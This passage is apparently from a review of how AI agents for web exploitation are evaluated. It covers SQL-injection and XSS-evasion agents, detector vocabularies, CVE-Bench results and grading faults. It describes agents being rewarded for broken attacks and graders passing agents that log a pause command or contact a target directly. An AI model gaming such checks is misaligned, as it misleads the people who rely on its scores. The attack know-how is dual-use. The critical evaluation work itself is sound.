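### The re-run with and without sanitisation

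McFadden and colleagues used SQIRL to show how much an oversimplified environment can raise a score. They trained one set of agents on the original practice flaws, some of which sanitise their input, and a second set on the same flaws with the sanitisation removed. They then ran both sets on test flaws with and without sanitisation, 20 times in each setting.

| Training | Test without sanitisation (95% interval) | Test with sanitisation (95% interval) |
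|---|---|---|
| All flaws | 88.5% (85.4 to 91.6) | 41.1% (33.9 to 48.4) |
| Only flaws without sanitisation | 88.7% (85.5 to 91.9) | 29.8% (22.9 to 36.8) |

The largest difference comes from the test targets. For agents trained on all flaws, the share of flaws found was 47.4 percentage points lower when the targets sanitised their input. The same agents took both tests, so their training can't be the cause, and the drop is far too large to be chance.

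Poorer training had a smaller effect. On sanitised targets, agents that had never practised against sanitisation found 11.3 points fewer than those that had. The interval for this difference, calculated by the method used for Link's two averages, is about 2 to 21 points, so practice against sanitisation probably helps, but the gain could be very small or nearly twice the estimate. The practice did not visibly reduce performance on the easy targets, where both sets of agents did equally well.

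Tests on unsanitised targets alone would have shown about 89% for either set, and the training would have appeared to make no difference. The simulation by Erdődi and colleagues has this limitation because its page never filters anything. They list this among their simplifications and present the result as a proof of concept.

Sanitisation may not account for the whole 47.4-point drop. The comparison isolates the filter only if the unsanitised test flaws are the same queries with their filters removed. Otherwise, some of the drop may come from harder queries. The benchmark also has only ten test flaws, and the intervals cover variation between training runs on those ten but not the choice of flaws. Another set of filters could give quite different percentages.

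The 41.1% seems inconsistent with the original study, where SQIRL found every held-out flaw. The number of attempts could explain the difference. The original agent had ten episodes per field and could learn between them, while McFadden and colleagues don't say how many their agents had. If an agent has a 41% chance of finding each flaw in one episode, ten independent episodes would find it more than 99% of the time. The true figure would be lower if some flaws are much harder to find than others. The original result also comes from a single trained agent, which may have been better than most.

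The re-run has no random baseline, so its 88.5% could reflect an effective policy or just easy targets. Easy targets are a plausible explanation because random choice found 32 of 33 production flaws in the original study. A learned policy should help most on sanitised targets, and testing a random version on them would have shown whether 41.1% is better than random choice achieves.

### A successor for template injection

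*RLAgent-GSSTI*, by Ma, Li and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to a related flaw, server-side template injection. Many sites build their pages from templates, and the flaw arises when the software that fills in a template treats a visitor's text as part of the template's code. One agent writes search rules for CodeQL, a tool that analyses source code. Other agents, arranged in a hierarchy, build the inputs that test for the flaw. Ma and colleagues call the method grey-box, but it uses the source code, which SQIRL does not.

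The whole system misses 11.28% of flaws, and Ma and colleagues report that it outperforms both static analysis tools and scanners. The rules alone miss 28.10%, while several of the other static tools miss every flaw. Those tools probably have no rules for this kind of flaw, so they are easy to outperform. A miss rate is also hard to interpret without a false-positive rate, because a rule that flagged every line of code would miss nothing.

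The abstract mentions no random baseline, so the reported rates are evidence that the complete system works, but not that its learned policies contribute. Ma and colleagues could test the two kinds of agent separately by choosing rules at random in the first stage and input pieces at random in the second. They report that their agents beat advanced scanners on targets with filters, and SQIRL's results suggest that such targets are the best place to look for a benefit from learning.

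## Evading cross-site scripting detectors: when altered inputs no longer work

Link and SQIRL attack a web application directly, and each checks whether its input took effect. Other agents attack a detector that screens inputs before they reach the application. These agents start from an attack that the detector flags and edit the text until the detector classifies it as harmless. Unless the researchers check the result, an agent can get credit for text that no browser would run.

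In *XSS adversarial example attacks based on deep reinforcement learning*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2022) trained an agent that evaded five cross-site scripting detectors on 92% to nearly 100% of inputs. Pasini, Maragliano and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the agent in *Cross-Site Scripting Adversarial Attacks Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* to find out why it did so well.

### The original agent

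According to Pasini and colleagues, the original study tested the agent against five detectors. Three were neural networks: a multilayer perceptron (MLP), the simplest kind; a convolutional network (CNN), which looks for short patterns; and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which reads a sequence in order. The other two, SafeDog and XSSChop, were commercial products. All five caught at least 96% of attacks before the agent altered them.

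Before the text reaches the neural networks, a preprocessing step undoes common disguises, converts everything to lower case and splits the text into tokens, such as tags, function names and web addresses. The vocabulary contains only the most frequent 10% of tokens, and every other token becomes the same placeholder, "None". Each network receives up to 200 tokens, each as a list of 32 numbers.

The agent can choose from 27 edits, which re-encode characters, change letter case, insert extra characters or comments, alter delimiters such as spaces and quotation marks, or rewrite parts of the script in an equivalent form. Two of the edits change only letter case, and the preprocessing undoes them.

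The state includes a record of the edits made so far. If the state includes nothing else, the agent has no information about which input it is editing. The detector's answers don't add any, because every answer before the final success is the same. The best policy would then be to apply the same sequence of edits to every input, which hardly requires reinforcement learning.

The agent gains 10 points when the detector misses the input and loses 1 point each time the detector flags it. Neither number depends on whether the input still works, so the agent can get the same reward for breaking an attack as for disguising it.

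### Two ways to lose an attack

Pasini and colleagues identified three threats to the original result. First, nobody could check it, because Chen and colleagues had not released their code, data or models and did not answer requests for them. Second, an edit may damage the attack so that a browser would no longer run it. Third, the attack may survive the edit but disappear in the preprocessing. If an edit creates tokens outside the vocabulary, the preprocessing replaces them with "None", and the network receives something that no longer resembles an attack.

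If the attack is lost only in the detector's preprocessing, the application still receives the original text, so the detector has missed a real attack. The weakness is then in the detector's vocabulary, and anything that produces unfamiliar tokens could exploit it.

To measure both effects, Pasini and colleagues built an oracle, the usual term in software testing for a program that decides whether a result is correct. It inserts an input into a template web page and compares the page's structure with and without it. If the structure changes, the oracle counts the input as an attack. For a set $M$ of inputs that are supposed to be attacks, the ruin rate is

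$$RR(M) = 1 - \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{m \in M} O(m),$$

where $O(m)$ is 1 if the oracle recognises $m$ as an attack and 0 otherwise. Pasini and colleagues applied it twice to the inputs that escaped detection, once as the agent had produced them and once after preprocessing.

Suppose an agent alters 100 detected attacks, 90 of them pass the detector, and only 30 of those 90 still work. The escape rate, as this literature calls the evasion rate, is 90%. The ruin rate among the escaped inputs is 60 out of 90, or 67%. The rate of working evasions is

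$$0.90 \times (1 - 0.67) = 0.30,$$

or 30%. An attacker cares about the 30%, and a paper that reports only the escape rate overstates it threefold.

### What the replication found

Pasini and colleagues used a public dataset of more than 15,000 harmless and malicious inputs. Filtering it with the oracle and balancing the classes left about 9,000 inputs for the detectors and 4,500 other attacks for the agents. They used proximal policy optimisation instead of the original soft actor-critic algorithm, which their software library offered only for continuous actions. They trained ten agents against each neural network but had no access to the commercial products.

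Both sets came from the same source because, in a preliminary test with two differently structured datasets, more than 60% of the attacks failed the oracle after preprocessing, before any agent had modified them. Chen and colleagues used separate datasets for their detectors and their agent, so this problem may have contributed to their result.

| | LSTM | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape rate in the original study | 92.0% | 99.7% | 99.2% |
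| Escape rate in the replication | 98.6% | 99.7% | 98.3% |
| Ruin rate of escaped inputs, as produced | 6.3% | 7.1% | 6.4% |
| Ruin rate of escaped inputs, after preprocessing | 97.3% | 97.8% | 92.6% |
| Tokens outside the vocabulary | 47.5% | 44.8% | 43.9% |

By the oracle's standard, the edits themselves rarely broke an attack. Multiplying each escape rate by the share of escaped inputs that still worked by that standard gives 92% to 93%, not far below the headline escape rates.

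During preprocessing, about 6% of the tokens in unaltered inputs fell outside the vocabulary, compared with almost half in the inputs that escaped detection. Only 2% to 7% of all altered inputs were still attacks after preprocessing, according to the oracle, and were classified as harmless by a network. The agents had mostly found a way to leave the network with very little information about the input.

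Pasini and colleagues accept that this is still a successful attack but point out that a defender could reject any input with unusually many unknown tokens. They did not test that filter or count how many harmless inputs it would block.

They also argue that any method whose edits create unknown tokens would achieve a high escape rate. That is a good reason to include a random baseline, but the replication doesn't include one or describe one in the original study.

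The vocabulary probably doesn't explain the original 99.95% escape rate against SafeDog, which matches inputs against rules. Some inputs may have escaped because they no longer contained an attack, but the replication could not check this.

### How much the oracle can establish

The oracle checks the structure of a page without running it. It would count an input that only made some text bold as an attack, because the structure changed. It would also count a broken script, as long as the element containing it survived. One of the 27 edits switches to an obsolete scripting language that current browsers do not run, and the oracle would probably still count the result as an attack. Link's success check does not run the page either, but it does look for a particular test script in a place where a browser would execute it.

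The true share of attacks that stop working when altered may therefore be well above 7%. Gabbireddy and Saha (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Obfuscated XSS Payloads for Machine Learning-Based Detection*, applied two fixed edits to each attack and ran a random sample of 200 altered attacks in a real browser. They compared the resulting pop-ups, console messages, network requests and errors with those of the originals. Only 88 (44%) of the altered attacks behaved the same way.

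Whether an attack kept its original behaviour depended heavily on the kind of edit. Combinations that included hexadecimal encoding preserved the behaviour of 3 attacks out of 75, while the other combinations preserved 85 out of 125. A language model asked to write disguised versions did worse than the fixed edits overall: 15 of its 100 versions behaved like the original. After training on edits that had passed the browser test, 22 of 100 did, but the 95% interval for the gain runs from about −4 to 18 percentage points if the two samples are independent.

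These figures can't be used to correct the replication's, because the edits differ and because requiring an exact match of behaviour is strict, since an altered attack could behave a little differently and still do its damage. But the figures are a reason to doubt a ruin rate of 6% or 7% that was measured without opening a browser.

### Adding the oracle to the reward

Pasini and colleagues then trained new agents with the reward

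$$r = \begin{cases} -2 & \text{if the oracle rejects the preprocessed input,} \\ 10 & \text{if the oracle accepts it and the detector misses it,} \\ -1 & \text{if the oracle accepts it and the detector flags it.} \end{cases}$$

| | LSTM | MLP | CNN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escape rate | 98.1% | 97.4% | 96.9% |
| Ruin rate after preprocessing | 0.01% | 0.11% | 0.08% |
| Tokens outside the vocabulary | 1.7% | 2.3% | 1.9% |

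With the new reward, the escape rate fell by only 0.5 to 2.4 points, while the ruin rate after preprocessing fell from over 90% to almost nothing. Applying the oracle to the old agents' inputs had already corrected the measurement and shown what the agents were exploiting, and the new reward made them stop exploiting it. Because the edits and detectors were the same as before, this is also the clearest evidence in the study that the agents learn something from their reward. They may have learned only to avoid the edits that create unknown tokens, however. Comparing them with random choice among the remaining edits would show whether they learned anything more.

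The new reward does not guarantee that the inputs work, because it applies the oracle only after preprocessing. The oracle's verdict on a preprocessed input can differ in either direction from its verdict on the input as produced. For example, an agent might encode part of a script in a place where browsers don't decode it. The preprocessing would decode it, the oracle would classify the result as an attack, and the agent would receive 10 points for an input that does nothing in a browser. Pasini and colleagues report no ruin rate for the new agents' inputs as produced, so the agents' rate of working evasions is unknown, even by the oracle's standard.

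As with Link, the same oracle is now used to compute the reward and measure the ruin rate, so the reported rate would stay near zero even if the agents had learned to exploit a loophole in the oracle. It was a more independent test of the old agents, which had never trained against it. A fair test of the new agents would run a sample of their inputs in a browser. The reward should also require the raw input to work, since that is what the application receives.

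It remains unclear why the detectors still fail. The new agents' inputs contain fewer unknown tokens than unaltered attacks do, yet about 97% to 98% of them evade networks that scored 99.8% on ordinary data. All three networks have the same accuracy, which corresponds to three false alarms and no missed attacks among 1,803 test inputs. This suggests that some simple cue separates the classes in the dataset almost perfectly. If the networks relied on that cue, an agent would only have to remove it to evade them. Arp and colleagues recommend comparison with a very simple classifier, which would have been useful here.

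### SSQLi and detectors of SQL injection

*SSQLi* (2023) describes a similar agent for SQL injection. Its state contains nine numbers describing the type of attack and flags showing which edits' effects are present in the input. This lets it adapt to different attack types, unlike an agent whose state records only its past edits. Of its 14 possible edits, eleven rewrite the query's syntax, two exploit differences between how a detector and the database interpret a query, and one adds words common in harmless traffic. The agent learns by soft actor-critic, which also encourages varied choices, and its reward comes only from the detector.

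The developers tested SSQLi against eight trained classifiers and two web application firewalls, which filter requests to a site. They report evasion rates of up to 97.39%. Two of the classifiers detected fewer than 5% of the attacks, while one that combines several models still caught about 60%.

The researchers did consider whether edited attacks would still work. They left out encoding because the agent applied it repeatedly and broke attacks in a way that was hard to reverse. They also ran a few example edits in MySQL and got the same results as with the unedited commands. They state that all 14 edits can be combined without changing the target of the attack, but an attempt can include up to 100 edits, and they report no test of the finished inputs in a database. Their evidence supports some of the individual edits, but their main result is still the rate at which inputs escaped detection.

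The test data raises another doubt because, as described, it contains no attacks. The developers collected 34,395 attacks and 45,991 harmless inputs, used 34,395 of each for training, and kept the remaining 11,596 harmless inputs for testing. The attacks used to measure evasion would therefore have to come from the data that trained the classifiers.

SSQLi did better than a deep Q-learning agent that used the same edits, but SSQLi trained for 50 passes through the data, while the other agent trained for 10. There was no random baseline.

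### Running the altered queries

*AdvSQLi*, by Qu, Ling and colleagues (2024), includes the test that *SSQLi* lacks. They built six deliberately vulnerable web services with real databases, sent them about 10,000 altered attacks from each of two methods, and compared the results with those of the original attacks.

One method used text-replacement edits from *WAF-A-MoLE* (2020), which at least two earlier reinforcement-learning agents had also built on. *WAF-A-MoLE* describes these edits as preserving the query's meaning, but after four steps, half of the attacks altered by this method no longer worked. Some replacements matched a few letters inside a longer SQL keyword and broke it. Qu and colleagues' own method first parses the query into a tree and replaces only complete parts with equivalents. All of its altered attacks worked, but Qu and colleagues started from only 100 attacks and don't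 guarantee the same result for every query.

Their method chooses edits by tree search rather than reinforcement learning, but they also tried choosing at random from the same edits. For one dataset and the most common type of web request, random choice achieved between 81% and 94% of the tree search's success rate on six of seven firewalls, and about half on the seventh. A random version of SSQLi might do similarly well.

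Even researchers who run their inputs don't always combine the results properly. Karakoc and Yilmaz (2026), in *Adversarial SQL Injection Generation with LLM-Based Architectures*, tested seven generators, most based on language models, against ten firewalls and a MySQL server. Between 21% and 64% of the generated inputs ran successfully. But the reported average "bypass rate" counts the MySQL test as an eleventh firewall. Without it, the top-ranked system's average falls from 22.7% to 18.6%, and the system drops to third place.

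Separate rates also leave the number of working evasions open. If a share $b$ of inputs passes a firewall and a share $v$ of the same inputs works, the share $w$ that does both satisfies

$$\max(0,\ b + v - 1) \le w \le \min(b, v).$$

For the winning system and one of the machine-learning firewalls, $b$ is 74.6% and $v$ is 64.2%, so the working-evasion rate could be from 39% to 64%. Karakoc and Yilmaz could find the exact rate by counting the inputs that passed both tests.

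## Language-model agents on web-exploitation benchmarks

An agent built on a large language model writes its own commands, whereas the agents described so far choose from a fixed set of edits or input pieces. A surrounding program, the scaffold, gives the model its instructions, runs each command and returns the output, and the model writes the next command. The model's general training already covers a good deal about web applications. Many of these agents get no further training for security work, but developers have trained some by reinforcement learning.

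### Tasks and grading in CVE-Bench

*CVE-Bench* (Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 40 real vulnerabilities in free, open-source web applications. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of flaws. The vulnerabilities all became public in May and June 2024, and each is rated at least 9 out of 10 for severity. For each flaw, the developers hosted a vulnerable copy of the application in an isolated environment and reproduced a working attack, which proves that the task can be solved. This work took 5 to 24 hours per flaw.

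The benchmark has two settings. In the zero-day setting, the agent gets the application's address and a list of eight goals, but no information about the flaw. In the one-day setting, it also gets the short public description of the flaw, as an attacker would soon after that description is published.

The eight goals are:

- making the site unresponsive
- reading the server's files
- creating a file on the server
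- reading a protected database table
- changing the database
- logging in as administrator
- raising an ordinary user's privileges
- making the server contact a forbidden address

The agent passes if it achieves any one of them. An automatic grader checks the state of the application afterwards, for example whether a database table has changed or when the administrator last logged in.

An agent passes if it achieves any of the goals, so it can pass without finding the flaw the task is built around. In one payroll application, an agent received the description of an SQL injection flaw but got in through a different, easier one in the login form. The benchmark is right to count this, since the break-in was real, but the break-in isn't evidence that the agent could use the description.

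### Scores from 2025 to 2026

In the first tests, three scaffolds all used GPT-4o, with up to 30 rounds of commands per attempt. Given five attempts per task, the best agents solved 13% of the 40 tasks (five tasks) in the zero-day setting and 25% in the one-day setting. The paper is inconsistent about the best one-day result, which its introduction gives as 13%.

Scores have risen a lot since then. *CyberEvolver* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports both later results from other work and its own. The CyberEvolver system rewrites its own scaffold after failed attempts. AXE is another agent for exploiting vulnerabilities.

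| Date | System | Setting | Attempts per task | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best GPT-4o agent | Zero-day | 5 | 13% |
| February 2026 | AXE | Zero-day, with inside information | 5 | 30% |
| February 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex | Zero-day, version 1.0, 34 tasks | 1 | 90% |
| May 2026 | CyberEvolver with Kimi-K2.5 | Zero-day, version 2.1 | Up to 16 | 37.5% |
| May 2026 | CyberEvolver with Kimi-K2.5 | One-day, version 2.1 | Up to 16 | 45% |

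In April 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 on the same version of CVE-Bench, and the same number of tasks, as GPT-5.3-Codex, and said it scored slightly higher than the company's previous models. SpaceXAI (called xAI until July 2026) also tested Grok 4.6, released in August 2026, on CVE-Bench.

OpenAI left out six tasks because of technical problems setting them up. GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77% on the full set if it had failed all six and 92% if it had solved them, so leaving them out has little effect on the score. The benchmark version could matter more, because the grading changed between versions 1.0 and 2.1.

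### Faults in the grading

Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), some of whom had also built CVE-Bench, drew up a checklist for agentic benchmarks in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*. The checklist's two main requirements are that an agent should pass the check only if it has done the task, and that it should be able to do the task only if it has the relevant skill. Of ten popular benchmarks, seven violated the first requirement and seven the second. The team then applied the checklist to CVE-Bench and found two faults.

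One fault concerned a type of SQL injection in which the attacker makes the database pause if a guess about its contents is right, then infers the answer from the delay. The grader searched the database's log for a pause command, but a command can appear in the log without the database executing it, so an agent could pass without learning anything about the data. Zhu and colleagues found that this raised measured performance by 32.5 percentage points, or 13 of the 40 tasks. SQIRL's success check has a similar weakness because it also looks for patterns in logged queries.

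The other fault was that the grader checked whether the forbidden address had received a request, but not where the request came from. The agent was on the same network, so it could contact the address directly without attacking the application. Zhu and colleagues suspected an error because agents met this goal so consistently. Blocking direct requests lowered the success rate by 10 percentage points, or four tasks.

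It is hard to say how much these corrections change any published score. The first scores were all below 32.5%, so they can't have come from the same set-up as the audit's uncorrected results. Fan and colleagues estimate from the audit's chart that the best agent's score fell from about 57.5% to 12.5% when the pause check was corrected, a drop of about 45 points rather than 32.5.

The timing of the corrections is also unclear. Zhu and colleagues describe them as part of the benchmark's development, but Fan and colleagues date them to version 2.0. If Fan and colleagues are right, OpenAI's scores come from a grader with both faults. Subtracting 42.5 points from 90% would still be wrong, because a capable model may have passed most of those tasks with real attacks, which the new grader would also accept. Running the same model on version 2.1 would show how much the faults affected its score.

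Version 2.1 had a fault of its own in tasks based on WordPress. The grader counted any difference between the application's final state and a snapshot from the start as a success, but it could take the snapshot before WordPress had finished setting up its database. WordPress's own changes could then count as an attack, so an agent that did nothing might pass. Fan and colleagues fixed this by taking the snapshot later.

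Grading faults can also lower scores. Zhu and colleagues found that OSWorld, a computer-use benchmark, understated one agent's performance on browser tasks by 28 points because some websites had changed since the developers wrote the checks.

### Flaws the model may have read about

A language model may have seen the test items during training, a problem known as contamination or data leakage. The flaws in CVE-Bench have been public since mid-2024, often along with their patches, and the benchmark's own code is also public. The zero-day setting leaves the description of the flaw out of the instructions, but a model trained in 2025 could recognise the application and remember the flaw, which would effectively put it in the one-day setting.

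Many companies run software with known flaws, so a model that remembers those flaws is useful for testing it. But remembering a flaw does not show that the model can find a new one, which is what a zero-day score is supposed to measure.

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues reviewed 72 papers that used language models in security research, all from leading security and software-engineering conferences in 2023 and 2024. They checked for nine pitfalls, including data leakage, and counted 47 of the papers (65%) as affected by leakage: 15 fully, 5 partly and 27 "likely". They used "likely" when, for instance, the test data had been online before the model's training ended but nobody could prove that the model had trained on them. More than half of the 47 papers were therefore counted because leakage was possible, without evidence that it had happened. The review has no category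 for agents that attack web applications, so its percentages are only a rough guide to this field.

Two of the team's experiments help show how much leakage matters. In the first, they trained a small model to recognise vulnerable code and deliberately added part of the test set to its training data. Adding 20% of the test set raised the model's F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, by 0.08 to 0.11. In the second, they tested whether seven existing models had memorised a public collection of vulnerabilities. They took 100 descriptions of code changes and 100 functions, gave each model the first half of each one, and asked for the rest. No model reproduced any of the missing halves, even approximately.

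Evertz and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that the models had not trained on that collection. It is weaker evidence that contamination gives no advantage, because remembering that a certain plugin fails to check permissions could save an agent most of the search, even if it recites nothing.

A better test uses flaws published after the model's training ended. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI did this with vulnerabilities from June to August 2026. GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0% and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 11.5%. Astra also found and used two previously unknown flaws. Irregular, a company that tests models for AI developers, describes a separate evaluation on real software and hardware in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. Astra's success rate was 63% on easy challenges, 30% on medium ones and 39% on hard ones, compared with 14%, 15% and 17% for Sol. Neither model solved any challenge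 at the highest level.

Most of these targets are not web applications, so the results can't replace a CVE-Bench score. But the results can't be explained by memorised test items, and they make it much more plausible that the rise in scores on older benchmarks reflects a real increase in ability.

### What can replace the random baseline

SQIRL's designers had built so much knowledge into its actions that choosing among them at random was a hard baseline to beat. A language model writes free text, and random text is almost never a valid command. A random baseline would therefore score close to zero on any reasonable benchmark, and beating it would be uninformative. Other baselines can replace it, though each measures something different.

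Running an agent that does nothing is a simple way to test a benchmark's grader. On τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, Zhu and colleagues found that such an agent passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent based on GPT-4o. Some of the tasks were impossible by design, and the grader counted an unchanged database as the correct result. The same test could have exposed the WordPress fault in CVE-Bench with almost no effort.

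T-Agent, one of the first agents tested on CVE-Bench, is a team of language-model agents, including an SQL injection specialist that can run the scanner sqlmap. Database access made up 68% of T-Agent's successful attacks in the zero-day setting. The CVE-Bench paper attributes this to sqlmap, which can find and exploit SQL injection flaws automatically. The tool can't be the whole explanation, because another agent also tried sqlmap on most of the tasks and did much worse. A fixed script that ran sqlmap on every application and submitted whatever it found would show how many of T-Agent's database-access successes needed a language model.

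Comparing an elaborate scaffold with a simple one that uses the same model shows how much the elaborate scaffold adds. The comparison is fair only if both scaffolds receive the same information, as results for AXE show. Wizwand's *Automated Vulnerability Exploitation on CVE-Bench zero-day vulnerabilities (test)* lists the figures below, which are for one attempt per task.

| System | Access | Tasks solved |
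|---|---|---|
| AXE | Grey-box | 25% |
| Single agent | Grey-box | 15% |
| AXE | Black-box | 7.5% |
| T-Agent | Black-box | 7.5% |

With equal access, AXE and T-Agent are level. Grey-box information raises AXE's score from 7.5% to 25%, so comparing its grey-box result with T-Agent's would make AXE seem more than three times as good. AXE's design does seem to help once that information is available, since AXE leads the single agent by 10 points, but that is a difference of four tasks out of 40.

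### Attempts, model versions and training runs

Language-model agents act partly at random, so another attempt at the same task may succeed where the first failed. Researchers therefore report pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If an agent makes $n$ attempts at a task and $c$ of them succeed, the usual estimate is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

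The fraction is the probability that $k$ attempts drawn at random from the $n$ all fail. With 4 successes in 16 attempts, pass@1 is 25%, pass@4 is 73% and pass@16 is 100%. All three describe the same agent, so a score means little unless $k$ is reported with it.

CyberEvolver gets up to 16 attempts at each target and changes its instructions and tools between attempts. To account for the repeated attempts, Fan and colleagues compared it with the original agent making 16 independent attempts with no changes.

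| Kimi-K2.5 on version 2.1 | Original agent, 1 attempt | Original agent, 16 attempts | CyberEvolver, up to 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-day | 18.3% | 20.0% | 37.5% |
| One-day | 26.1% | 37.5% | 45.0% |

In the one-day setting, CyberEvolver leads a single attempt by 19 points, but 11 of those points come from making more attempts. In the zero-day setting, extra attempts hardly helped, and nearly all of the lead comes from changes to the scaffold. CyberEvolver beat the original agent in all 16 combinations of model and test that Fan and colleagues tried, so the advantage is unlikely to be luck. CyberEvolver also uses extra computation between attempts to diagnose its failures, so the comparison matched the number of attempts but not the total computation.

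Making 16 attempts on a practice target takes only computing time, but on a company's systems, monitoring might notice the first few. OpenAI gives this risk of detection as one reason for reporting pass@1, averaged over three attempts.

Repeated attempts measure how much one model's results vary by chance, but those results may not hold for the model's next version. In the review by Evertz and colleagues, the most common pitfall was failing to identify the model precisely. It affected 62 of the 72 papers at least in part, and none of them discussed it. To test how much this matters, the reviewers used three versions of GPT-4 to repeat a published experiment on detecting hate speech. The versions found 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. Readers of a paper that named only "GPT-4" could not tell which result to expect.

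Models trained further by reinforcement learning also vary between training runs. McFadden and colleagues measured this kind of variation in Link, but training a large model 20 times is usually too expensive.

### Training a language model by reinforcement learning

*Pentest-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained in two stages of reinforcement learning to do penetration testing, the authorised simulation of attacks. In the first stage, the model learns from walkthroughs, written accounts of how people solved practice challenges. It produces one step at a time and receives a reward for each. In the second, it works through whole challenges in an interactive environment, where it can learn to recover from its errors.

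The learning algorithm is group relative policy optimisation, a relative of proximal policy optimisation that does without a critic. In its standard form, the model makes a group of attempts at the same task, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r_i$ with the group's average:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the reward is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and two of eight attempts succeed. Each success then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6, so the algorithm makes the successful sequences of commands more likely. If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is 0, so the attempts provide no training signal.

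*Pentest-R1* tested the trained model on two sets of hacking challenges, Cybench and AutoPenBench. The model significantly outperformed other open models and was comparable to the best proprietary models of the time. These results are evidence for the complete system, but the other models differ in size and original training, so its lead over them could come from a better starting model. Measuring the contribution of reinforcement learning requires comparing the trained model with the same model before training, using the same scaffold and number of attempts.

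*A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026) reports that fine-tuning the open model Qwen3-32B to imitate 1,000 walkthroughs, without reinforcement learning, more than doubled its score on AutoPenBench, to 72.72%. That is 24 of the 33 tasks, up from at most 11. The survey also concludes that reinforcement learning with automatically checked rewards produces the strongest gains. To support that conclusion for a system like Pentest-R1, the baselines should include a version trained only to imitate the walkthroughs, because much of the improvement may come from the walkthroughs rather than from trial and error.

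Walkthroughs also make it harder to keep a test held out. Of AutoPenBench's 33 tasks, 11 use publicly known vulnerabilities, including Heartbleed and Log4Shell, which are both widely documented. Developers can remove the benchmark's own tasks from the training data and still leave in a walkthrough for the same flaw on another machine. They would have to remove every walkthrough that covers a tested flaw, and even then the model may know the flaw from its general training.

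As with Link, a loophole in the success check does more harm if the check also supplies the reward. A model trained on the original CVE-Bench grader could have learned to put pause commands in the log, which would have raised its score.

Even with a sound check, a higher pass@1 doesn't show that training taught the model to solve new kinds of task. Suppose a model solves 20% of tasks in one attempt and 45% within 16 attempts, and after training it solves 40% in one attempt. Training may have made the model reliable at tasks it could already solve occasionally. That is still useful when every failed attempt risks alerting the target, much as SQIRL's learned policy was useful in production because it saved requests. To find out whether the trained model can also solve tasks it couldn't solve before, researchers would have to give both versions many attempts at each task and compare which tasks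 each version solves at least once.
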